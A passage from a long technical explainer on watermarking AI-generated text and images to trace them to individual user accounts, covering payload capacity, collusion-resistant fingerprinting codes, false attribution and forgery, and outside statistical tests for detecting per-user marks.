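where $p$ is the share of tokens whose preceding context has already occurred in the text. The system leaves those tokens unmarked, because using the same shuffle twice would upset the average. In unmarked text, the corresponding probability is $q_0 = 2^{-m}$. The best case is a model that finds all words equally likely, which makes $\beta-\alpha$ equal to $2^{-m}$ as well. With one bit per position, the share of blocked words then falls from 1/2 in unmarked text to 1/8 in marked text, or to 1/5 if a fifth of the contexts are repeats.

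A standard bell-curve approximation turns these shares into a number of tokens:

$$T_{\min} \approx \left(z\,\frac{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}+\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)}}{q_0-q_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z$ is about 2.33 if the detector is allowed to miss 1 percent of marked texts and wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked ones. The formula gives about 27 tokens without repeats and 49 with a fifth repeated. These are the minimums for recognising a one-bit mark under ideal conditions, so a whole account number in ordinary prose takes many more tokens. Jiang and colleagues also found that four bits at one position need more than twice as many tokens as two bits, so they used one bit per position and lengthened the message by adding positions.

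In tests of StealthInk, LLaMA-2-7B continued 500 news articles, each carrying a 24-bit message. StealthInk read 87.5 percent of the bits correctly from 200 tokens and 92.0 percent from 300. If errors were independent, it would have recovered the whole message from only about 4 percent of the 200-token texts and 13 percent of the 300-token texts. Yoo's method read 94.4 percent of the bits from 200 tokens but made the writing somewhat worse, whereas StealthInk's texts were no less predictable than unmarked ones. Replacing 30 percent of a 300-token text reduced StealthInk's bit accuracy to 83.2 percent, and the two paraphrasing programs reduced it to 61.2 and 57.0 percent. In 2025, then, a provider could embed a number without visibly changing the text, but usually could not read the whole number back from a few paragraphs.

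### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues largely overcame this problem in September 2026 with WeaveMark. It builds on BiMark, a 2025 method that also keeps the word distribution unchanged on average. BiMark adjusts the probabilities in ten rounds before each token and uses all ten to encode the same bit. WeaveMark divides the rounds among several bits, so each token gives evidence about more of the message. The first round indicates a bit's correct value 72 percent of the time and the tenth only 57 percent, so WeaveMark also shuffles which bits get the more reliable rounds.

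WeaveMark then adds an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the message. It looks for the valid message that best fits all the votes, giving little weight to close ones. A simple majority would treat 100 votes to 99 the same as 100 to none.

With 200-token texts from LLaMA-3-8B, Park and colleagues recovered 89.8 percent of 32-bit messages, compared with 20.8 percent for BiMark. Spreading and shuffling the rounds raised the recovery rate to 55.9 percent, and the error-correcting code accounted for the remaining increase. The code made the message longer, which left less evidence for each bit and lowered bit accuracy from 96.7 to 90.5 percent, but the software could now repair most of the errors. BiMark with the same code recovered 80.6 percent of messages, so a provider could get most of the improvement by adding well-known codes to an older method.

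After the researchers replaced 10 percent of the words with synonyms, they still recovered 86.0 percent of the shorter, 16-bit messages, compared with 30.7 percent for BiMark. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 accounts, which would be enough for a large company's staff but not for a popular chatbot's users.

*MC²Mark* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also preserved the word distribution. It reported nearly perfect accuracy for short messages and beat the next best method by almost 30 percent for long ones. *HiMark* (October 2026) embeds a message through several rounds of a tournament between candidate tokens. Claude's and Gemini's watermarks also use tournaments, so their basic technique does not prevent them from carrying a message. But *HiMark* still describes reliable extraction as difficult because there is so little evidence for each bit.

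Taken at face value, WeaveMark's result means that about 150 words can carry an account number long enough to distinguish 4 billion accounts, and that the provider can read it correctly nine times out of ten. But the test conditions were favourable, because a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, was continuing news stories, which leave many free choices of wording. Yoo and colleagues found less room for a message in answers that began by restating the question, and in text from the largest model they tried. Today's chatbots are far larger than LLaMA-3-8B and often give factual answers or write code, so identifying their users may take longer texts.

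### Detecting short snippets and tracing longer texts

People rarely publish one complete answer from a chatbot. They ask follow-up questions, copy passages from several answers and add their own sentences. Proofs about text watermarks covered only a single response to a single prompt until Cohen and colleagues designed a multi-user watermark with a proven guarantee for text assembled this way. Their motivating example was a scammer's chatbot.

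The system has one function for detecting the mark and another for tracing it to a user. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a text contains close enough copies of at least $k$ blocks that the model wrote for a user, tracing will identify that user and nobody else, except with negligible probability. The blocks can come from any of the user's conversations and appear in any order. The underlying zero-bit watermark determines how much a block can change and still count as a close copy.

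The provider can tell from a single block that its model wrote a text, because every block carries a mark from one of the $2L$ keys and a match with any of them is enough. To trace the text to an account, the provider needs blocks for all or most of the positions in the number. In the three-bit example, a snippet with a single block might match only B0. The provider would know that its model wrote the snippet, but the account could be any of the four with 0 in the middle.

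An incomplete number still narrows the search. If a longer snippet revealed ten of the 31 bits, the number of possible accounts would fall from 1.2 billion to about 1.2 million, and someone who also knew the user's city or employer might narrow it much further. Posting only short texts doesn't fully protect the user, because an investigator who knows that the same pseudonymous author wrote several posts can combine them. Each post may supply bits that the others lack.

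### When several users combine their texts

A watermark that encodes a plain account number becomes unreliable when several people mix their outputs. Suppose the holders of chatbot accounts 101 and 011 combine their outputs in one leaflet. Both numbers end in 1, so the last bit still reads 1, but the leaflet contains marks for both 0 and 1 in the other two positions. The two writers can choose which passages to keep so that the watermark reads 111 or 001, which are other people's account numbers.

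Cohen and colleagues prevent this with fingerprinting codes, which are used to trace pirated copies of digital content. For example, a studio that sends a film to several reviewers can make a different combination of small changes to the scenes in each copy. If one copy leaks, the combination identifies the reviewer. Reviewers who work together can splice scenes from their copies, but where all their copies agree, they have no other version to use. The combinations in a fingerprinting code are chosen so that any spliced copy still resembles at least one of the copies it was made from too closely to be a coincidence.

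The provider assigns each account a long codeword from such a code instead of a short number, and embeds it in the text with the two-keys-per-bit method. If up to $c$ users combine their outputs, the provider can identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent user. The provider isn't guaranteed to identify more than one, because the group might publish text from only one member's account. If both keys for the same position match, this suggests that several users were involved, and Cohen and colleagues propose using such matches to identify more of them.

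For this guarantee, the found text must contain

$$k = O\!\left(c^2 \log^2(c)\,\log(n)\,\lambda\right)$$

blocks. In this formula, $k$ is the number of blocks that survive in close enough form, $c$ is the largest number of colluding users the system can handle, and $n$ is the total number of users. The security parameter $\lambda$ sets how small the chance of failure must be. The $O$ means that the formula shows how the requirement grows but leaves out a constant factor. It applies to two or more colluders, since $\log(c)$ is zero for one.

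The amount of text required depends much more on how many users collude than on how many there are in total. Growing from 100 million to 1.2 billion accounts raises it by only 13 percent. Going from two colluders to three multiplies it by more than five, and going from three to four almost triples it. The percentage increase then shrinks with each additional colluder, to about 31 percent from ten to eleven, but a system that can handle ten colluders needs around 276 times as much text as one that can handle two.

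Most of this growth comes from the factor $c^2$. If $c$ people contribute equally, each supplies about $1/c$ of the text, so the extracted string resembles each person's codeword less as the group grows. A longer code reduces chance resemblances to innocent users' codewords, but only in proportion to the square root of its length. The code's length therefore has to grow with the square of $c$ to distinguish contributors from innocent users. The factor $\log^2(c)$ comes from the code Cohen and colleagues chose, which works even when half of the positions are blank.

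The missing constant makes the result impractical for ordinary texts. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant for their chosen code as very large but don't give its value. For an older code that tolerates no blanks, they give a length of $100c^2 \ln(n)\,\lambda$. With two colluders, 1.2 billion users and $\lambda = 10$, a modest setting in cryptography, each codeword in the older code would have about 84,000 bits. Covering every position would take about 1.8 million blocks, far more than a book contains. Cohen and colleagues also mention another code that appears much more efficient, but they could not work out exactly how it would perform.

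The proof also assumes an undetectable watermark, which most text watermarks are not. If colluders could tell which key had marked each block, they could keep only blocks for a few positions and leave the rest of the codeword blank. For other watermarks, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee tracing only if the published text includes nearly everything the model wrote for the group. They suspect that weaker watermarks would still work well enough in practice.

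Tracing with a fingerprinting code is also slower than reading an account number. The provider extracts the codeword once, with $2L$ runs of the detector, then compares it with the codewords of all $n$ users, one by one. If the provider already has a list of suspects, it can check only their codewords.

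## How the wrong person can be named

A system that traces text to accounts can make three kinds of error. It can flag unmarked text (a false positive), miss marked text (a false negative), or recognise marked text but pick the wrong account (a false accusation). *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) uses these terms.

If all users share one key, a false positive means only that someone wrongly believes a text came from an AI. But if each user has a separate key, flagging a text also names an account, so a false positive points to a person who may never have seen the text.

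### Why more users mean more chance matches

In the earlier example, a passage has 100 free choices of wording and the threshold is 70 matches. A single key wrongly flags about 4 in every 100,000 unmarked passages. A provider with 100 million per-user keys has to try them all, and about 4,000 will reach the threshold by chance. The highest-scoring of these will typically match 77 or 78 choices. The key of the account that generated a marked passage matches only 70 on average, so picking the highest score would usually name the wrong person.

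If each key has a probability $p$ of matching an unmarked text by chance, the probability that at least one of $N$ keys does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $Np$ is small. To keep the overall error at one in a million with 100 million keys, the provider can allow each check to err at most once in $10^{14}$.

That takes more text. Suppose again that marked text matches its key in 70 percent of the free choices. With one shared key, an average text needs about 146 free choices before the chance of so many matches by coincidence falls to one in a million. With 100 million keys, it needs about 363. In the example paragraph from Every, 8 of the 55 words were free choices, and at that rate 146 choices take about 1,000 words and 363 take about 2,500. Real detectors can work with less text because they check several scores for each word, but they also need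 more as the number of keys grows.

The provider would miss the marked texts that score below average, which are about half of them. To catch nine in ten marked texts, it would need roughly 490 free choices.

Each tenfold increase in users adds only about 27 to the number of free choices a text must contain. A large service could therefore trace long documents with few chance matches, but not short posts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), a paper on a fast text watermark, warns against testing very short texts even for a mark that doesn't distinguish between users.

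### Tests on text

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens, with Guanaco-7B, a small chatbot model. To imitate a service with 100,000 users, the researchers added accounts that had generated nothing but could still match a text by chance. They set the threshold for an overall false-positive rate of one in a million. They traced about half of the texts to the right account and missed the rest, but never picked the wrong account for a text they had flagged.

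With no errors in about 50,000 flagged texts, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. It is probably much lower, because a marked text should contain no more matches for another account's key than an ordinary text does. A threshold that prevents false positives therefore also prevents most false accusations.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, found far more false positives than Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues. With thresholds tuned for accuracy, the detector wrongly flagged 17.8 percent of unmarked texts when there were 20 possible user IDs and 29.5 percent when there were 2,000. The two results are compatible because Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate and accepted that they would miss half of the marked texts, while Fu and Russell allowed more false positives in order to miss fewer. A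 provider's success rate at tracing text therefore means little without its false-positive rate.

Fu and Russell reduced false positives by using some words to show that the model wrote the text and others to identify the user. The first group carries a mark that is the same for everyone, and the software uses only that mark to decide whether a text is marked, so extra users don't add chance matches. In a test with 1,000 IDs, this cut false positives from 23.1 to 10.9 percent. With a method that divides the vocabulary into lists, as Yoo's does, it cut them from 12.0 to 1.8 percent. But it also leaves fewer words to identify the user. The share of texts that the system handled correctly in every respect fell from 75.4 to 71.5 percent in the first test, though it rose slightly in the second.

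All these calculations assume that each token is an independent test, like a coin toss. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues checked this by running detectors with ten different keys on 100,000 unmarked passages from Wikipedia. They found many more false positives than the formulas predicted, mainly because some passages were repetitive. A list can repeat the same few tokens many times, and if they match the key once, they match it every time. For one unmarked article about a genus of insects, the calculated odds of so many chance matches were 1 in $10^{21}$. That article would have passed even the threshold for 100 million users.

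The researchers fixed this by counting each combination of a word and its preceding context only once. They also used better statistical tests, and the error rates then matched the predictions in nearly every setting. But a million tests can't confirm an error rate of one in $10^{14}$, so a provider has to trust the formula for rates that low.

### Misread account numbers

Software can also identify the wrong person by misreading the account number in a watermark. If a service assigns 31-bit numbers to 1.2 billion accounts, more than half of the possible numbers are in use, so misreading a single bit is more likely than not to produce another customer's number.

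The StealthInk watermark, by Jiang, Wu and colleagues, would let software read the whole 24-bit user number correctly from only about 13 percent of 300-token texts. If every number were assigned to a user and the software accepted every reading, the other 87 percent would name the wrong person. WeaveMark does much better, but about one in ten of its readings is still wrong, and the provider must recognise and reject these.

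Longer numbers reduce the risk of naming the wrong person because most of them can remain unused. A misread 128-bit number almost never belongs to anybody. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, which deals with images, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also gave each new user a mark that differed as much as possible from all existing ones. Their figures imply that with 100,000 users and 64-bit marks, any two marks differed in at least 14 bits. The system accepted a reading only if it matched a user's mark in at least 58 bits, so it could name the wrong user only if it had misread at least eight bits.

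### Tests on pictures

With unedited pictures, Jiang, Guo and colleagues traced more than 94 percent correctly even for the user with the lowest accuracy among 100,000, and average accuracy stayed close to 100 percent with a million users. They found almost no false positives, but they checked only 1,000 pictures for them, which is too few to rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000.

The researchers calculated results for 100 million users and reported that tracing remained accurate. But false positives would be a problem at that size if the provider kept the 58-bit threshold. Even if the software read random bits from unmarked pictures, about one picture in 2,200 would match some user's mark. In practice, some bits come out as 1 more often than others. With the unevenness the researchers assumed, their formula gives an upper limit of 6 percent for the share of unmarked pictures that would be false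 positives, though they found that it tends to overestimate. Raising the threshold to 61 bits would bring the rate for random bits below one in a million.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built the mark into the image model and gave each simulated user a copy with its own random 48-bit signature. They also aimed for one false positive in a million. The first two rows of this table are their thresholds, and the others follow from the same formula:

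| Number of users | Bits that must match, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 46 |
| 100 million | 48 |
| 1.2 billion | Even 48 is not enough |

A watermark's payload may be too short to identify users safely even if it is long enough to give each of them a unique signature. A 48-bit payload allows 281 trillion signatures, but with 1.2 billion users, about four in every million unmarked pictures would match someone's signature perfectly by chance.

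With 100,000 users, the researchers traced 98 percent of unmodified pictures. They traced only 40 percent of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed, but they never named the wrong user. *Towards Effective User Attribution for Latent Diffusion Models via Watermark-Informed Blending* (2024) reports 99 percent accuracy among 20,000 users at the same false-positive rate. *WAVES* (2024), which tested several image watermarks against attacks, found that identification became more fragile as the number of users grew to a million. Strict thresholds remain the usual safeguard. *CLaW* (2026), a method for tracing pictures, also rejects the best match if it falls below a threshold chosen to keep false attributions rare.

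### When the match is right and the person is wrong

A strict threshold doesn't help if the mark is genuine but the account holder isn't responsible for the text. Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot to summarise housing law and posts the answer online. A stranger copies it into a leaflet and adds threats against a landlord. The threats carry no mark, so a detector can find only the charity worker's account.

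The detector may identify that account even if much of the leaflet is unmarked. If half of the free choices come from the chatbot, the overall match rate falls from 70 to 60 percent. At that rate, about 1,470 free choices would still be enough to single out one account among 100 million. Testing each paragraph separately could show which parts carry the mark, but a paragraph contains less evidence than the whole document, and each additional test makes a coincidental match more likely.

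The wrong person can be named even when everyone acts in good faith. People forward chatbot answers to colleagues and quote them in articles, and the copied text keeps the mark. Anthropic warns that people may excerpt marked content or combine it with other material, and describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" evidence that Claude processed the content.

If a volunteer uses a chatbot to translate a dissident's essay, a per-user mark in the translation points to the volunteer rather than the dissident. When a chatbot proofreads a text, it usually changes too few words for a mark to identify the user. But if the text already carries another user's mark, most of the original words remain, and that mark may still point to the first user.

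Critics of Claude's watermark have raised the same concern about authorship, although the mark doesn't identify users. *Claude AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts* (Malinga, 2026) reports warnings from South African AI experts that the watermark could lead to false claims about who wrote a text. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even perfect detection might reveal little about a person's intellectual contribution. That paper is about academic publishing, but an investigator who traced a translation to an account would face the same difficulty.

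Even when one account generated the whole text, someone other than the account holder may have been using the account. Families and colleagues share logins, and anyone who stole a password would produce text with the victim's mark. Companies also build their own products on Claude, and Anthropic marks their output too. If Anthropic gave each account its own mark, all of a product's users could share the mark of the company that built it. Finding the individual would then require the company's records.

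### Forged marks

Someone could also frame an account holder by imitating their watermark. Researchers have shown that an attacker can forge some text watermarks without the key by studying watermarked text. According to Jiang, Wu and colleagues, this weakness affects methods that make certain words more common, including Yoo's and Qu's. If each account had its own key, the attacker would need text generated by the victim's account, but many people publish the text they generate.

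Jiang, Wu and colleagues claim that StealthInk is harder to forge because its word choices match those of unmarked text on average. Including the time in the message also gives an attacker little opportunity to study any one version of the pattern. The researchers tested the claim by adapting a known attack to marks that carry a message. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out a better attack. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* includes no such test of its method and leaves forgery to future work.

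For images, Jiang, Guo and colleagues report that one published attack worked against several marks that add the same kind of pattern to every picture, but failed against many that adapt to the picture, including Stable Signature. They conclude that forgery is still difficult for outsiders but easy for anyone with full access to the watermarking system. An employee with such access could put any customer's mark on any picture.

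Adapting the mark to the picture doesn't always prevent forgery, however. InvisMark, the method named in Paint's Content Credentials, adapts its marks this way, but its inventors could still copy a mark from one picture to another. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) list false attribution among the main attacks on watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. They expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat all three.

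### What a match can show in an investigation

A match above a strict threshold is strong evidence that some of the text came from the named account, unless someone forged the mark. It doesn't show who was using the account, who published the text or who wrote the unmarked parts.

Even when the error rate is one in a million, the chance that a named person is innocent can be much higher. If a provider scanned a billion unmarked texts, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them and name an account each time. If the same scan also found 1,000 texts that really were marked, about half the matches would be false.

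The strength of a match therefore depends on how investigators came to test the account. Suppose 102 of a text's 146 free choices match a suspect's key. If investigators had tested only ten people they already suspected for other reasons, the chance of any of them matching this well by luck would be about 1 in 110,000. If they had searched 100 million accounts, they would expect about 90 innocent ones to match at least this well. They must choose the ten suspects before seeing any scores, because picking the ten best matches from the full search would carry the same risk of chance matches as the search itself. Jiang, Guo and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with evidence such as IP addresses, or by leaving out users the provider has verified as trustworthy.

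The most useful corroboration is the original conversation. It can show that the user asked for a harmless summary or a translation, and comparing it with the published text shows what somebody added later. If the provider has deleted its copy but can still read the mark, an innocent user may have lost the best evidence in their defence. Login times and device records can help show who was using the account. The website or printer that handled the published text may have records of who supplied it.

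A request identifier in a picture's watermark can help investigators tell whether the mark was copied from another picture, while an account number alone can't. The identifier leads to the record of a single generation. If that record includes a fingerprint of the original picture, investigators can check whether the original resembles the picture they found. If the mark was copied, the record would be for a different picture. Young and colleagues recommend having a person review fingerprint matches, since different pictures can produce the same fingerprint.

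Combining the watermark readings from several outputs corrects random misreadings. When Jiang, Guo and colleagues did this with pictures known to come from the same user, average accuracy rose from 99.8 percent to almost exactly 100. But it does not help if a thief generated all the pictures with a stolen account, because they would all carry the innocent account holder's watermark.

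## Testing from outside whether outputs are marked by user

A user without the key can't read a watermark but can look for its effect on word choice. In the basic test, the tester sends one short prompt many times from each of two accounts and counts how often each next word appears. The counts should agree apart from chance if the accounts share a key, but may differ by more than chance if each account has its own.

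The test works because the tournament in Claude's and Gemini's watermarks leaves word frequencies unchanged only on average over many seeds. The seed is computed from the key and the last few tokens, so if a tester gets the model to write the same few words before every choice, the seed stays the same and the key's bias toward certain words shows up in the counts. With two equally likely words and a single tournament round, a word that scores 1 appears 75 percent of the time instead of 50 if the other word scores 0.

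### A worked example

Suppose the tester asks a model to finish Anthropic's sentence "The weather today was cold and" with either "overcast" or "grey", 200 times from each account. These counts are invented:

| | "overcast" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | 146 | 54 |
| Account B | 104 | 96 |

"Overcast" makes up 73 percent of the answers on account A and 52 percent on account B, or 62.5 percent overall. A standard significance test divides the gap by the scatter that chance would produce if both accounts had the same underlying probability:

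$$z = \frac{0.73-0.52}{\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 4.3.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 70,000 tries.

A test with one sentence can easily miss a per-user key, because two different keys may have the same effect on it. In a single round, a key favours "overcast" a quarter of the time, "grey" a quarter of the time and neither word the other half. Two unrelated keys therefore agree on three sentences in eight on average, and on all of ten different sentences only about once in 18,000 tries.

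Testing ten sentences, with 200 answers to each from each of two accounts, takes 4,000 requests. Testing ten sentences also makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear by chance, so the tester should count only gaps that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. With 200 answers per account, the test would still detect a difference between 75 and 50 percent about 97 percent of the time.

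### What else can make two accounts differ

A significant gap means that something differed between the accounts, but it may not be the watermark.

| Other cause | Why the counts differ | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | One account reaches a newer version | Alternate between accounts and request a fixed version by name |
| A/B experiment | The provider is trying out two versions on different users | Add accounts and see whether they fall into a few groups |
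| Personalisation | Saved memories or earlier chats change the model's preferences | Turn memory off |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions vary between apps, plans or regions | Use the developer interface with identical instructions |
| Different servers | Hardware or settings slightly change the probabilities | Spread requests over several days and locations |

A less obvious cause is that some watermarks, like StealthInk, skip contexts they have already used. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out that a provider could keep one list of used contexts for everybody or a separate list for each user. With separate lists, two accounts that share a key could give different counts if only one had already used the sentence.

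The tester should also compare counts from the same account on different days. If they differ as much as counts from two different accounts, there is no reason to suspect per-user keys.

The pattern of differences between users' outputs can also help distinguish a watermark from personalisation. A watermark that uses the last four tokens favours the same next tokens after "today was cold and" regardless of how the sentence began, but changing one of those four tokens changes which ones it favours unpredictably. Personalisation would normally depend on the meaning of the sentence. For example, a user whose saved chats are full of British spelling might get "grey" more often in every sentence about the weather.

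### What researchers have found using only prompts

Gloaguen and colleagues used this property to test whether a model has a watermark at all. They asked models to complete sentences such as "I bought 3333" with one of four fruits. They combined ten sentence openings with nine digits and collected 100 answers for each combination. A watermark was suggested if changing the digit changed the fruit the model chose most often in the same way after every opening. The researchers shuffled the results 10,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce such a pattern.

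The researchers tried this on seven open models with eight settings of a watermark that favours part of the vocabulary. The typical result was significant in 54 of the 56 combinations and never significant for an unmarked model. The test also detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B, as well as watermarks whose key was picked at random from three. The researchers estimated that 8,100 requests would cost $2.43 at late-2024 prices. They found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the companies hadn't said these models were marked.

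Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, designed one test for many kinds of watermark. They had a model write a few random words, such as "A one cat", and then answer a question, such as naming a country with a large population. Answers that follow the same random words usually come from the same state of the watermark's key. The researchers measured how the answers shifted when the random words changed, and whether a similar question produced the same shifts. Averaged over nine models, the similarity of the shifts was 0.03 without a watermark and ranged from 0.25 to 0.81 across eight watermarks. This version needed about 10,000 answers, while a simpler one needed only 1,000 but missed two of the watermarks.

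Liu and colleagues detected several watermarks that leave word frequencies unchanged on average. Outsiders may therefore be able to detect a watermark even if its provider says it doesn't alter the model's word distribution.

In September 2026, Desyatirikov (*Watermark Claims Under Test*) tried Gloaguen's test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked. Ten versions of the test found no watermark. An experiment on a small open model suggested one reason. SynthID-Text marks each context only the first time it appears, and if the system also counts contexts in the prompt, it doesn't mark them when the model repeats them. When the small model's watermark counted prompt contexts, the test could no longer distinguish the marked model from an unmarked one. The weather example would fail in the same way, because its prompt contains the sentence that the model has to repeat.

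Desyatirikov therefore gave Claude a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and had it write the number without spaces, so that the output did not appear in the prompt in the same form. Claude then had to pick one of four fruits. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. Fable 5.1 chose kiwis about 70 percent of the time when the number ended in 1 or 2, but about 20 percent of the time when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. Two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked showed no such pattern.

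This result was not conclusive. Fable's safety filter refused 44 percent of the requests and refused some digits more often than others, which broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model from another company also had digit preferences as large as Fable's.

Better evidence came in November, when Desyatirikov sent the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models, both of which Anthropic had since added to its list of marked models. The share of the model's favourite fruit now varied by as much as 47 percentage points between digits, up from 12, and the pattern closely matched Fable's. Sonnet 5 refused nothing this time, so a filter could not explain the change. Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed a similar pattern. The other comparison model, Haiku 4.5, did not, and nobody has explained why.

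The simplest explanation is that most of these models use the same watermark keys. But the audit did not compare accounts. If Anthropic gave each account its own key and used it for every model, a tester working from one account would see the same agreement between models. Testing this would require repeating the experiment from a second account. The November test took about 2,300 answers on Sonnet 5.

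A two-account version would also avoid one of the audit's main problems. If the model naturally picks kiwis more often after certain digits, it does so on both accounts, and the bias cancels out in the comparison. Uneven refusals could still distort the result, so the tester would also need to compare refusal rates.

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a different outside check, in which an accredited auditor without the key would judge whether a text looks more like the provider's marked or unmarked output. This could help someone who disputes a detector's result. But it might not show whether outputs are marked by user, because texts from all accounts could pass as marked whether or not the accounts shared a key.

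### Ways to hide a per-user mark from testers

Comparing word counts can miss some marks that identify users. If the watermark carries a request identifier, which changes with every answer, its word preferences largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, and both accounts give similar counts. Desyatirikov's results are some evidence that Claude's watermark doesn't work this way. If the repeated pattern in those results comes from the watermark, Anthropic isn't using a fresh key for each request.

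A provider can also hide a watermark by switching between keys. Liu and colleagues designed a method called Water-Bag, which picks a key at random from a small set for each answer. Every key has an opposite that favours the words it disfavours, so each word appears as often as it would without a watermark. With eight keys, the similarity score in one version of their test fell from 0.32 to 0.07, close to the 0.06 of an unmarked model. The provider's own detector, which tries every key in the set, still made no errors on unedited text but did worse than before on reworded text.

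A provider could use Water-Bag to identify users by giving each account its own set of eight keys, though Liu and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. The two-account test would then find nothing, however many answers the tester collected, because the opposite keys cancel out. The tester would instead have to look for links between several choices within the same answer. The provider would have eight times as many keys to try, but by the arithmetic for chance matches, a text would need only about 24 more free choices.

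### Marks that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that a watermark can hide from every practical test. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program $D$ can tell the marked model from the original without the key. The program may send any prompts it likes and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. It also has access to the unmarked model, which an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually lacks. Formally,

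$$\left|\Pr\!\left[D^{\,\mathsf{Model},\,\mathsf{Model}}(1^\lambda)=1\right]-\Pr\!\left[D^{\,\mathsf{Model},\,\mathsf{Wat}_{sk}}(1^\lambda)=1\right]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The first term is the probability that $D$ outputs 1, or "marked", when both systems it can query are the original model. The second is the probability of that output when one of them is the marked model $\mathsf{Wat}_{sk}$, which uses the secret key $sk$. The term on the right shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter $\lambda$, which measures the strength of the cryptography. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$.

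Christ and colleagues achieve this by preventing testers from repeating a seed. Their system writes the beginning of each answer with ordinary randomness and tracks how unpredictable the text has been. Once the text has used about $\lambda$ bits of randomness, the whole opening becomes the seed for the rest of the answer. Two answers almost never share an opening, so they almost never share a seed. If a tester forces the model to write a fixed phrase, the phrase contains too little randomness and the system leaves it unmarked.

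The system then works with text written as zeros and ones. For position $i$, it uses the key and the opening $r$ to compute a number $F_{sk}(r,i)$ between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if this number is no larger than the model's probability of a 1. To anyone without the key, the number looks random, so the model appears to choose normally. The detector uses the key to try every possible opening in the text until the later bits fit the numbers computed from one of them unusually well. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

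The same result applies to comparisons between accounts. Suppose a provider gives accounts A and B separate keys for an undetectable watermark. The difference a tester can detect between A and B is at most the sum of each account's difference from the unmarked model. Both differences are negligible, so their sum is too. Cohen and colleagues proved that their watermark for tracing users is undetectable when it is built from an undetectable zero-bit watermark. In theory, a provider could therefore trace long texts to accounts without any efficient outside test revealing it.

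If a tester finds no difference between accounts, that is evidence against simple per-user keys but not against undetectable ones. Finding a shared watermark doesn't rule out a second, hidden one. Christ and colleagues' method works with any model, including one whose output is already watermarked, although the first mark may leave fewer choices for the second.

In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues described Christ and colleagues' undetectable text watermark as not yet practical, mainly because generating text with it was slow. They also found that a simpler watermark could borrow part of the idea by leaving a word unmarked when the words before it were too predictable. This weakened the provider's detector, but it weakened their outside test faster. A provider that accepts a weaker watermark can therefore make it harder to detect from outside without meeting the full cryptographic definition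 of undetectability.

### Marks on selected accounts

A provider could also mark only a few people's output. Someone who finds no per-user mark in their own output therefore can't conclude that other people's output is unmarked. If a provider individually marked 1,000 out of 100 million accounts, testers with 10,000 randomly chosen accounts would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a marked one. They would need about 300,000 accounts to raise that chance to 95 percent.

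Accounts created for a test are especially unlikely to be on such a list, so a journalist who fears being singled out should compare the account they normally use with several others. A difference that persists after they control for personalisation would justify further investigation. If they find no difference, the provider may still have marked the account earlier, or may start later.

The provider could also apply the mark only to long answers, or only to answers on a particular subject. It could easily recognise thousands of identical requests to choose between two words and switch the per-user mark off for them. Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect watermarks that were inactive on every second request, but their test would find nothing if the watermark were inactive on all of the test's prompts.

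### What only the provider can show

Inspection is easier when the marking software runs on the user's own device. CyberInsider reported that Li found Paint's hidden identifier by examining a program file on a Windows computer. An investigator can look for the same code on any computer with that version of Paint, even if the mark would be hard to detect in a finished picture. Users who download an AI model can also compare their copies, which will differ if each carries its own watermark, as with the Stable Signature.

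Claude and most other large chatbots run on their companies' servers, so outsiders see only the answers. They can't inspect the code that chooses each word or check whether it works the same way for every account. Inspecting Microsoft Paint has a similar limit, because it doesn't reveal what Microsoft's server records.

Wider access to the detector wouldn't settle whether outputs are marked by user either. A detector that returns only "marked" or "not marked" could try every account's key and return "marked" if any of them matched. To an outsider, it would look the same as a detector with one shared key.

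*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that users reasonably assume the worst when nobody can independently verify a provider's claims. More outside testing would address part of that worry by exposing crude per-user marks, if there are any. For undetectable or selective marks, the provider has to supply evidence from its own systems.

The most important evidence is the code that creates the seed, because it shows whether an account number or anything else about the user affects the choice of words. The provider would also have to show how many keys exist, how it assigns them and what any payload contains. According to Desyatirikov, Anthropic has not disclosed how many keys it uses for Claude, how it rotates them or when it skips marking.

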